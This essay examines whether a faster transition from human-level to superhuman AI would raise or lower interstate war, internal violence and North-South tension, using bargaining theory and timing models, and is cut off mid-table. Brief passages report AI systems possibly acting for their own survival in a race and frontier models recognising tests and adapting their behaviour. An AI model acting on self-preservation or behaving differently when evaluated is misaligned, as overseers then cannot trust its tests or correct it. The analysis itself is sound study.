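# From Human-Level to Superhuman AI: Would a Faster Transition Mean More Conflict or Less?

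## The two-sided argument about the speed of the transition

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that does most intellectual work about as well as capable people. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The time between them, the transition interval, could be months, years or decades, and people who expect both to arrive disagree about how long it will and should last. Some argue that a short interval is safer because, in a long one, poor countries would lose work long before any abundance reached them and rival powers would spend more time in fear of each other. Others argue that a long, gradual interval is safer because people need time to test and control each stage and rivals need time to adjust.

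AI systems in late 2026 prove conjectures that had been open for decades, write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. People disagree on whether this is already human-level AI, partly because they set the threshold for it in different places.

### Where the interval begins and ends

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who leads the decentralised AI project SingularityNET and helped to popularise the term AGI. In a podcast interview, Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he defined AGI as the ability to generalise beyond one's training roughly as well as people can. He contrasted this with a definition he attributed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, under which a system that does 95% of human jobs might qualify. A system could meet Altman's standard by training on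 all those jobs and still fail Goertzel's. By his own standard, Goertzel thought AI had not yet reached human level in 2026. In a debate that year with the podcast host Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he kept to his estimate of about 2029, give or take a few years.

The end of the interval is defined just as loosely. In *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, Goertzel told Koetsier that a superintelligence is significantly more intelligent than the whole human species at its best, which is a much higher standard than outperforming the best individual. Two forecasters could agree on how much progress each year will bring and still report intervals of different lengths because they define superintelligence differently.

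For the argument about poverty, a more important complication is Goertzel's claim, also made to Koetsier, that language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, might make 80 to 95% of jobs obsolete without ever reaching AGI, because most paid work repeats what somebody has done before. If he is right, the economic trouble could start before AI reaches human level, and a faster transition from there to superhuman AI would remove only part of it.

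### Four clocks

"Speed" in this debate runs together at least four quantities.

The arrival date is when AI reaches human level. It is easy to confuse with the interval between human-level and superhuman AI, but the two are separate. Human-level AI could come early and superhuman AI decades later, or both could come late and close together. Shapira offered Goertzel an imaginary dial that would halve the time to every coming research breakthrough, and Goertzel said he would turn it up, partly because his own group would then still get there first. Turning it up would bring the arrival date forward, but his answer is about AI research in general and is weak evidence about how long he would like the interval to be. The open letter of March 2023, which asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, is also weak evidence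 about the preferred interval. It proposed a pause, meaning a deliberate delay between having a capability and extending or deploying it, but at a point well short of human level.

The length of the interval is the quantity that "faster" and "slower" refer to here unless the text says otherwise. The best-known classification comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises it. A fast takeoff, in Bostrom's terms, takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He describes the climb with a ratio:

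rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve for a given effort. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow in two stages. Human-level AI would attract money and researchers, and later, at a point he called crossover, the system would start to do most of the work of improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall, for instance because a project can buy more hardware. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that nobody could rule out a slow one.

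The guide sets out this reasoning in ten steps but does not accept it. It mainly questions how a project would reach crossover at all. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend half a percent of their working hours on searches, Google saves 0.05% of its labour, and the next improvement arrives hardly any sooner. The loop becomes strong only when a system supplies nearly everything that goes into its own improvement. The discussion under the guide also questions Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI might shoot ahead by reading the whole internet, since it would probably have done so before reaching human level. Today's language models support that objection, because they have already been trained on most of it. The doubt about reaching crossover is less convincing now that AI does so much of the laboratories' programming.

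Bostrom's labels can mislead in a discussion of war and poverty. Goertzel's estimates of months to a few years sound fast but are moderate on Bostrom's scale. A fast takeoff on that scale would be over in days, too quickly for job losses or military mobilisation, so most of the dispute about conflict concerns moderate takeoffs and the shorter slow ones.

AI progress is smooth if capability rises in small, predictable steps rather than jumps, and a smooth rise can still be fast. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, distinguishes speed from smoothness by comparing well-known positions. It attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, the view that capability will jump around human level and then explode. It describes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, as expecting an explosion without a jump, with the world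 economy doubling in about a year at some point along the way. It describes the economist Robin Hanson as expecting neither a jump nor an explosion, but still an economy that doubles every few weeks or months. All three expect change that would be very fast by today's standards, but only Yudkowsky expects a jump.

Whether AI capability rises smoothly or jumps matters for conflict because the first project to reach a jump may gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. If capability rises smoothly, even steeply, the other projects can at least see roughly how far behind they are.

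The last clock is how fast benefits spread. Cheap medicine would not reach a village in Chad on the day superhuman AI arrived in California. Goertzel himself said in crypto.news' *SingularityNET's Dr. Ben Goertzel on AGI, crypto and the end of jobs* that the spread of technology lags behind the loss of jobs in places like the Central African Republic. Benefit sharing, which gives other countries access to AI or to the income from it, is one way to speed up this clock without changing the other three.

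The time that the benefits of superhuman AI take to reach a poor country should be measured separately from the interval between human-level and superhuman AI, because it can make up most of the country's wait. The country goes without both its old work and the new abundance for roughly the length of the interval, plus the time the benefits take to arrive, minus however long its jobs last after AI reaches human level. If the interval is three years, the benefits take another ten, and the jobs disappear at once, the country waits thirteen years. If the interval is only six months, it still waits ten and a half.

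Six months, three years and fifteen years will represent the range of opinion on how long the transition might take. None is a forecast, but each is close to someone's estimate. In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel expected AI to become significantly superhuman within six months to a year of reaching human level. Three years is the top of a range he gave in 2025. Fifteen years is one year less than the gap between the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and the "singularity", when machine intelligence far exceeds humanity's, in 2045. If human-level AI came at the start of 2029, the three intervals would end in mid-2029, early 2032 and early 2044. A legislature could pass very little in six months. Three years fits within a single American presidential term, while fifteen years is longer than most governments now in office would last and long enough for a child to go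 through school.

### Three kinds of conflict

Transition conflict covers three things with different causes, and an interval that reduces one of them could make another worse.

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons worry about war between states. Such a war would involve countries able to build or seize frontier AI, above all the United States and China, each afraid of ending up at the other's mercy. Violence within states has more to do with income. Governments that lose tax revenue while their citizens lose wages may face riots, coups or civil war, even in countries with no AI industry. The third kind of conflict is North-South tension, which is political conflict between rich countries and poor or middle-income ones and need not involve fighting. Poor countries have few means of attacking rich ones, so the hostility might take the form of broken agreements, closed markets or a search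 for new patrons. It could also feed the other two kinds of conflict if great powers took opposite sides.

The poverty argument for a short interval is mainly about violence within states and North-South tension, while the rivalry argument is about war between states. A person could accept both, or accept one and reject the other.

### Goertzel on both sides

Goertzel accepts the main parts of both arguments and acknowledges the tension between them. In a 2023 interview with Fox News Digital, which Lanum reported in *Super AGI and the Matrix*, he described what might happen once AI had eliminated 30, 50 or 70% of human jobs. He thought rich countries, even the United States, would eventually have no choice but to adopt a universal basic income, an unconditional payment to everyone. Poor countries could not afford one. They would also lose the factory and mining work that rich countries now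 send them, because robots would do it at home or abroad. Their people would be left with subsistence farming, which feeds a family but doesn't pay for medicine, electricity or a phone. He pictured half the world farming with no money and the other half at home playing video games.

Goertzel did not think rich countries would pay to support poor ones. He noted that they spend a tiny share of their income on aid while about half of Ethiopian children suffer stunted brain development from malnutrition. He thought transfers from rich to poor would solve the problem, but that nobody wanted to make them. He remained optimistic about the end state, in which a friendly superintelligence provides for people whatever country they live in, but he saw no way to avoid "very unpleasant mayhem on the route to the happy place."

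Lanum reported that Goertzel accepted Kurzweil's dates, which would mean the mayhem lasted about sixteen years. Yet in the same interview Goertzel added that a human-level machine would rewrite its own code and design its own hardware, so curve fitting would no longer be much use for prediction. By May 2025, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, he was calling Kurzweil too pessimistic and expected a gap of one to three years. The difference matters to his argument because emergency aid might carry a country through a two-year crisis, while a sixteen-year crisis would need something closer to a permanent system of transfers.

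Goertzel made his case for going slowly in the same Future of Life Institute episode. He argued that a human-level AI could make itself perhaps ten times more capable through better software alone, and could have radically better chips within a couple of years. Caution about altering itself would probably hold it back. He thought the most responsible course would be to proceed by "baby steps", making a small change, seeing how it works out in the world, and undoing it if it goes wrong. He allowed that the AI might argue convincingly for doing everything at once, and might even be right.

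Baby steps need trust among rivals, but Goertzel could not see where it would come from. He thought it almost certain that several parties would reach human-level AI at about the same time, because employees change firms and take secrets with them. The owners of an American system would not hold it back if they believed a Chinese one was racing ahead. An open network of developers would not hold back either if a centralised rival wanted to outlaw the network and jail the people who built it. Goertzel added that the AI systems might join the race themselves, each treating the other's lead as a threat to its own survival and to its makers, a possibility that comparisons with nuclear weapons usually leave out.

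None of this is a call for a short interval. The nearest Goertzel comes is a remark to Shapira that the biggest risks, both of suffering and of extinction, fall between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when people will be trying to use the new systems for their own ends. On Digital Disruption he said that powerful people misusing early AGI could make five, ten or twenty years very unpleasant. But in the Shapira debate he also said that an AI whose makers had done their job well would not upgrade itself at top speed. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* rejected the idea that the only choices were to throttle AI development or to plunge ahead recklessly. His preferred solution is an open AI with no single owner. His organisations are building this, so his support for it should be discounted somewhat for self-interest, but his description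 of the problem doesn't depend on that solution.

### The premises

The case for a short interval needs roughly the following premises. Most of F1, F2 and F4 comes from Goertzel. The rest is added to connect his worries to a recommendation for a short interval, which he does not make.

- F1. AI at or near human level removes a large part of paid work in poor countries well before superhuman AI makes goods abundant.
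- F2. Rich countries support their own citizens through this period. Poor countries cannot afford to, and rich ones will not pay for them.
- F3. The resulting poverty and inequality cause violence within poor countries and hostility towards rich ones.
- F4. Superhuman AI ends the shortage, and its benefits reach poor countries soon after it arrives.
- F5. Rival powers fear one another throughout the interval, so the danger of war builds up with every year it lasts.
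- F6. Shortening the interval does not raise the danger in each remaining year by enough to cancel the gain.

If all six hold, a shorter interval means less transition conflict. F1 to F4 form the poverty argument, F5 is the rivalry argument, and both rely on F6.

There are also two arguments for a long interval. One concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The other concerns how states behave. A rising power cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can tempt the declining side to launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from growing stronger.

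- G1. People learn whether an AI system is safe largely by testing it in use, and some of that testing takes time that more capable AI cannot compress.
- G2. Faults in superhuman AI are much harder to survive or reverse than faults in the stages before it, so people must find them early.
- G3. A rapid rise shifts power between states faster than they can adjust their defences and agreements, and this makes preventive attack more tempting.
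- G4. Governments, firms and workers use extra time well: they build transfers, retrain people and spread the technology.
- G5. The leading developers and states can trust or check one another well enough to go slowly together.

If these hold, a longer interval means less conflict and fewer accidents. Unlike the others, G5 concerns whether anyone can bring about a slow transition. A long interval might be better for everybody and still be impossible to achieve.

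Goertzel's own laboratory has produced a small piece of evidence for G1. He told Shapira about an experimental agent that rewrites its own code and sometimes disables itself in the process. His team responded by having it try changes on a clone first. He had also worked on the mathematics of whether an AI keeps its goals as it modifies itself, and had concluded that a well-designed superintelligence very probably would. He could not show this for a system barely at human level, because it has too little capacity to predict what a change will do to it. If early systems are the least stable, developers have good reason to move carefully while working with them, but also some reason not to stay at that stage for fifteen years.

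F2 and G4 can hardly both be fully true. If governments leave the poor without help for as long as the crisis lasts, extra years only add to the suffering. If they use those years to build a system of transfers, F2 is false and most of the poverty argument fails. Goertzel sides with F2. He told Lanum that Western politics is reactive and would not deal with the problem until it hit, and he mocked the idea that anyone could work out in six months how to pay a basic income in the Congo. But this also weakens the case for a short interval, because six months is too little time to build such a system. Whether poor countries would need one afterwards depends entirely on F4.

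F5 and F6 both turn on how the risk of war depends on time. As an illustration, suppose rival powers run a 2% risk of war in each year of the interval. The total risk is then about 1% over six months, 6% over three years and 26% over fifteen years. On those figures the short interval is much safer, and its yearly risk would have to rise to about 45% to make six months as dangerous as fifteen years. G3 is in effect the claim that the yearly risk could rise sharply, because the same shift in power in less time gives the losing side more reason to strike while it still can. Over a long interval, the yearly risk might instead fall as rivals got used to each other and worked out rules. A flat 2% is therefore a doubtful assumption, and improving on it requires explaining why states fight over a shift in power when they could bargain over it.

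## Bargaining theory: when a shift in power leads to war

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division the war would have produced and sharing what it would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to do this. He set aside leaders who ignore the harm war does and leaders who benefit from war while others suffer, although he thought the second group very important in practice. That left the harder case of rational leaders who act for their whole country and still end up fighting.

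Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and the war would destroy 20% of its value, so each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4, and there are many such splits. Fearon showed that a range of bargains like this exists under very broad conditions.

Several familiar explanations of war don't show why states fail to reach a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. No world government exists to stop states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they choose to. The security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, explains why states are afraid but not why they cannot settle. A declining power may want to attack before a rising one overtakes it, but this isn't a full explanation either, because the rising power should want to avoid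 a war while it is still weak and so has a strong reason to offer concessions.

Fearon found two convincing explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem. He also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but noted that states can usually offer something else in compensation.

### Secrets and bluffs

States know more about their own forces and determination than their rivals do, and each has reason to exaggerate them. Suppose a challenger's chance of winning is either 30% or 70%, and only the challenger knows which. If war still destroys 20% of a territory worth 1, fighting is worth 0.24 to a weak challenger and 0.56 to a strong one. The defender can offer 0.56, which either would accept, and keep 0.44. If it offers 0.24 instead, it keeps 0.76 when the challenger is weak, but a strong challenger will fight, and war is worth only 0.24 to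 the defender. On average, the smaller offer leaves the defender with more unless it thinks the probability of facing a strong challenger is above about 62%, so a sensible defender will often accept some risk of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this a trade-off between risk and return.

The challenger cannot solve the problem by announcing its strength, because a weak challenger would make the same announcement. It may also not want to prove its strength. For example, a government that demonstrated it could break into a rival's command network would show the rival what to repair.

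AI makes such guesswork harder. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments might go to war, each believing it would probably win. One might not know that a covert cyberattack had already weakened it.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

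The commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose the prize now yields 1 every year, and each state has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff today. The whole prize is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. War settles ownership for good but destroys 20% of the prize, so its value to a state is 8 multiplied by its chance of winning. At first the chances are even, so war is worth 4 to each state, while a permanent even split would be worth 5 to each.

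Now let one state's chance fall to 0.4 next year and stay there. In Fearon's model the rising state makes all the demands, and once it is stronger it will demand so much that the declining state is barely willing to accept. Whatever the rising state promises today, the declining state can count on no more from next year onwards than war would then be worth to it. The best the rising state can do is to hand over the whole of this year's prize as well. The declining state therefore fights if:

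its value from war now > this year's whole prize + discount factor × its value from war next year

War now is worth 4 to the declining state. The alternative is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.2, or 3.88, so the declining state fights. To keep the peace, the rising state would have to hand over 1.12 this year, but the prize is only 1.

If the same fall happens in two steps of 0.05, the peace holds because the rising state has enough time to make the necessary concessions. In the first year, the declining state would get 4 from war and up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.6 = 4.24 from peace. In the second, it would get 3.6 from war and up to 3.88 from peace. The rising state can prevent war by giving it 0.76 of the first year's prize and 0.72 of the second year's, and can then cut the declining state's share to 0.32.

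The declining state in this example attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it fears a later attack. Fearon's example was the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it leverage over the American economy.

Powell derived a more demanding condition for war. He asked how much a rising state could credibly promise, whoever makes the demands. It will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, but it might leave everything else to its rival. On Powell's condition, war is unavoidable if:

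the declining state's value from war now > this year's whole prize + discount factor × (value of the whole prize − the rising state's value from war next year)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 4.8), or 5.68, well above 4. Peace is possible, though Powell's condition does not guarantee it. If the odds start even, the declining state's chance of winning would have to fall by more than 33 percentage points in one year before every credible promise would be too small to satisfy it.

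The two conditions differ over who gets the savings from not fighting, which are worth 2 here. Fearon's condition assumes hard terms, with the rising state taking all the savings. Under generous terms, the most that Powell's condition allows, the declining state gets them all. Actual terms will usually fall somewhere in between. In the example, the declining state would stay at peace if it could count on keeping just 7% of the savings. An attack over a ten-point fall is therefore easy to avert, and a profitable trading relationship or a treaty with modest penalties might be enough. An attack over a forty-point fall would be much harder to avert.

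Powell showed that the same mechanism explains two other ways in which wars start. If striking first gives a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. And if the thing in dispute is a source of strength, a state that concedes some of it will be weaker in the next round of bargaining. Taiwan might be an example, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Fearon noted that one way to avoid war is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. This is why European powers that gained territory used to compensate the others.

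### Three intervals compared

Suppose superhuman AI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, reducing a rival's chance of winning a war from 50% to 5%. If the decline is steady and the other numbers stay the same, the length of the transition makes a large difference.

| Interval | Fall in the rival's chance of winning | Hard terms | Generous terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen years | 3 points a year | Peace | Peace possible |
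| Three years | 15 points a year | War | Peace possible |
| Six months | 45 points within one year | War | War |

On hard terms, the rival attacks if its chance of winning falls by more than about 8 percentage points in the first year. These figures support premise G3, that a rapid shift makes preventive attack more tempting. They also undermine the assumption of a constant yearly risk, since there might be no year in a fifteen-year interval when an attack made sense.

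Keeping the peace over fifteen years, however, requires large concessions. On hard terms, the leading state would have to give its rival about 62% of the prize in the first year, just as it was starting to pull ahead, and few governments could defend that at home.

The choice of a year as the bargaining period also matters. On hard terms, a shorter period would change little, because the outcome depends on the speed of the decline. On generous terms, if two states could strike a new bargain every month, only a fall of about 26 points or more in a single month would force them into war, and even the six-month interval might pass peacefully. But arms negotiations usually take years.

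Even if all the numbers were right, the table would not give the probability of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. By that account, they cannot explain why one particular crisis led to war when another that met them did not, because the difference is a matter of chance.

A fast rise in AI capability also need not bring a fast shift in power. If both rivals reached superhuman AI at the same time, their relative power might hardly change, however quickly they got there. Much depends on how far behind the second country is, and a faster transition turns the same delay into a larger gap in capability. If the transition from human-level to superhuman AI took six months, a rival six months behind would only just have reached human level when the leader became superhuman. The same delay would be a sixth of a three-year transition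 and a thirtieth of a fifteen-year one.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Its contributors disagree about whether there will be much of a lead. Two of them, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for anyone to exploit the gap.

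Armies change more slowly than software. In the same collection, Fearon points out that someone still has to build factories for a new weapon and train people to use it, and Karl Mueller of RAND expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to absorb AGI widely. A six-month climb in AI capability might therefore shift military power over several years, which would move this case towards the middle row of the table. Cyberwarfare is the main exception, because an army can use new software without building anything.

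### A shift too fast to stop

A state can launch a preventive attack only if it notices the danger in time and has the means ready. If the transition from human-level to superhuman AI ended before a rival could notice and strike, no preventive attack would occur during it. A transition of a few days might be fast enough. One of six months probably would not be, unless the side in the lead could hide its progress, because a government can carry out an already prepared missile strike or cyberattack within days.

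A rival that foresees such a leap has reason to act before it begins. Suppose the rival expects its chance of winning to drop from 50% to 5% at some point, all at once and without warning. Each year it can attack at even odds or wait and risk missing its chance. With the same numbers as before, on hard terms it attacks once it thinks the probability of the drop in the coming year is above about 19%, and on generous terms the threshold is about 74%. Either way, the attack could come before anyone has human-level AI. The argument that a short interval leaves fewer years for fear (F5) covers only the years after human-level AI arrives, and some of the fear may move to the years before.

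In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their case against racing on this problem. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind calls for the United States to race: that superhuman AI would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that only an extremely rapid leap could bring such an advantage, because during a gradual rise other states would build comparable systems or see defeat coming and intervene. But governments that understand what a rival's leap would mean have reason to attack before it is complete.

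They see only three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war, and think none is likely to help. First, its rivals might not grasp what is at stake, but then it would have no need to race them. Second, it might hide its progress, which would be very difficult for a project of that size. Third, its rivals might think they could still win, but then they must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to spare for safety. Spying would not remove the problem, because the lead disappears if a rival can steal the research, and a rival that cannot steal it has more reason to attack.

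This is a good reply to people who hold both assumptions, but it is weaker as a prediction. A rival might see the data centres and measure their power use without learning whether the leap was a month or five years away, so it might attack far too early or wait too long. The rival would also have to believe it could keep the war limited, since full nuclear retaliation would be as bad as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman suggest it could use cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even tactical nuclear weapons, with some risk of escalation. They conclude that states should prefer slow, cooperative development and would choose restraint if each could trust the other to do the same.

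### Whether visible progress would steady rivals

In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that private information is a reason to develop AGI faster. She sees the main danger as a long period before AGI in which governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge one another. Faster development would shorten the period, provided that rivals could watch that development happen. She also expects AGI itself to calm crises, because it could forecast how sanctions or a blockade would play out and so give leaders on both sides similar expectations from the start.

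Strictly, this is an argument for human-level AI arriving earlier. It applies to the transition interval only if the years after human-level AI are just as uncertain as the years before, which is plausible, but Kreps doesn't argue it. If AGI calms crises as she hopes, the years after it arrives might even be safer, and there would be less reason to hurry through them.

Kreps assumes moderate transparency, enough for governments and competing companies to follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. Yet she also writes that AI has no visible indicators comparable to missile counts, and that much of the important progress is in data, private code and computing clusters that outsiders cannot easily assess. She acknowledges that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secretive might be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy. Her remedies include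 tracking computing power and energy use, which would reveal the size of a project but much less about what its systems could do.

Published test results have limits too, because even honest ones might mislead a rival government. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. They also expect racing to encourage secrecy. If so, Kreps cannot simply assume that fast progress would be visible.

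If states could see each other's AI progress, they would misjudge each other less, but the commitment problem would remain. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states know exactly how strong they are now and how strong they will be next year, and they still fight if power shifts fast enough. A government that watched its rival go from human-level to superhuman AI in six months would have a strong reason to attack, even with good information.

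Powell gives a historical example of information making war more likely. In the 1930s Britain did not know how much Hitler wanted, and it made a series of concessions to try to satisfy him. As it learned more, it became more certain that he wanted more than it was willing to concede, and it went to war. Transparency is most useful when states can accept what they learn, which is more likely if power shifts slowly.

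Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would put it between about 2040 and 2055. That timeline looks increasingly doubtful. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Vaynman and Volpe thought AGI could emerge within five to ten years, while Mueller said only that he did not expect it before the 2030s.

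How much a faster transition helps depends on how far away AGI is. Halving the wait removes ten years of uncertainty if AGI is twenty years away, but only one year if it is two years away, and everyone must then adjust twice as fast. Brundage thinks the current pace is already dangerous in itself because competition leads developers to cut corners on safety.

### Nuclear weapons and limited attacks

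The assumption that war destroys only 20% of the prize is unrealistic for nuclear powers. If war destroyed 80%, fighting would be worth only two years' prize multiplied by a state's chance of winning, or one year's prize at even odds. The rising state could match that by handing over the prize for a single year. Even on hard terms, the declining state would then gain nothing by attacking, even if its chance of winning were about to fall to zero.

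Fearon's 2025 chapter argues that AI is unlikely to undo this kind of deterrence. AI would have to let its owner destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or stop nearly every weapon the rival fired back. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and choose its moves by tossing a coin, since intelligence alone can't predict the result of a toss. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop smuggled bombs or underwater drones.

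Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and even a United States made far richer by AI could not safely invade it. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more, unlike in a wrestling match, where the stronger side can win even if it cares less. If he is right, the fall from 50% to 5% is misleading for any dispute over a nuclear state's survival, however long the interval is.

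He makes some exceptions. AI could help a state seize less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Trying to restore deterrence after a technical advance could itself be dangerous. His main argument does not depend on when AGI or superintelligence arrives, but he finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising because they would make panicked responses more likely.

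Fearon doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is a fair reason not to rule out a weapon that breaks deterrence, though it gives no reason to expect one. More practically, they argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

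Nuclear deterrence also does less to prevent small attacks. Mueller's chapter lists possible targets for a state that wants to slow a rival's AI programme, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and researchers. The state could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. A threat to answer minor sabotage with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, and any threat of retaliation deters less if the attacker expects to stay hidden.

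A small attack achieves less than war, which in the bargaining model settles ownership for good. Sabotage might delay a rival by a year. That would triple the length of a six-month transition but lengthen a fifteen-year one by only about 7%. Fast transitions therefore make sabotage more valuable as well as making war more tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient whatever the pace of progress, which would reduce what an attacker could gain.

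### What leaders believe

Mueller argues that deterrence depends less on the speed of progress and the real effects of AGI than on what leaders believe about them. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This advice is hard to follow because AI companies have good reason to exaggerate when seeking investors.

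He does not think war is the likely result. Deterrence usually works, and leaders tend to avoid risks they recognise as large. China might also be content to follow closely behind American companies and make better use of their discoveries, in which case attacking those companies would defeat its purpose. But he cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race.

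A country that already has AGI might attack too. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash examine whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. The first country to reach AGI could strike to stop others from catching up. It would then be the one that feared decline, and a longer interval before superhuman AI would give it more time to worry about losing its lead.

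The newsletter *Import AI*, discussing the paper under its later title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, summarized the paper's answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It added that this leaves policymakers with an awkward choice, because they need to understand what AI might do, but the better they understand it, the more reason they may see to attack.

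Rendall and colleagues doubt that most policymakers believe in superintelligence yet, and expect many to dismiss it as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think preventive war would become much more likely if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

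Disbelief that power is shifting could prevent an attack during a short transition if it lasted until the transition was over. It could not last through a fifteen-year transition, but governments would have time to check whether their fears were justified and to bargain while the shift was still small. The worst case may be a transition of a year or two, which would give a sceptical government time to become convinced but force it to choose between attacking and giving in before it could negotiate an alternative.

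## Timing models: how long to wait before going beyond human level

Researchers use timing models to work out what speed of transition would be best if somebody could choose it, whereas bargaining theory takes the speed as given and is used to study how rival states would respond. In timing models, a single decision-maker for the whole world can launch a dangerous but valuable technology now or spend longer making it safe.

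The most detailed model is in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, for later work.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

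(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The limit is that high almost entirely because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom compares AI development to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He prefers this to the comparison with Russian roulette that critics often make.

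Bostrom adds in a footnote that x could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that, by this arithmetic, killing 97% of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years would roughly break even. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy, not what is acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out.

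### Waiting for the risk to fall

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting, as a patient might postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, but one in forty people still dies each year.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose life after a successful launch is so long that the years before it hardly count. The decision-maker then only wants as many as possible of the people alive today to survive both the wait and the launch. Let p be the current risk of catastrophe, k the rate at which it falls, and m the death rate during the wait. A little more waiting improves the odds at a rate of k × p. It also costs lives at a rate of m, but those deaths only matter to the result if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

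p = m / (m + k)

If the risk halves every year, k is about 0.69. With m at 1/40, the decision-maker should launch when the risk falls to 3.5%. A risk that starts at 20% takes about 2.5 years to fall that far, and Bostrom's full formula gives almost the same answer. If the interval is so dangerous that m doubles, the threshold rises to 6.7% and the wait shortens to about 1.6 years. With m back at 1/40 and the risk falling by only 5% a year, the threshold is 33%. The starting risk of 20% is already below that threshold, so the decision-maker should launch immediately.

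The same simplified model gives the share of people alive today who could expect to survive if the launch came after six months, three years or fifteen years, starting from a risk of 20%:

| Assumption | Six months | Three years | Fifteen years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk halves every year | 85% | 90% | 69% |
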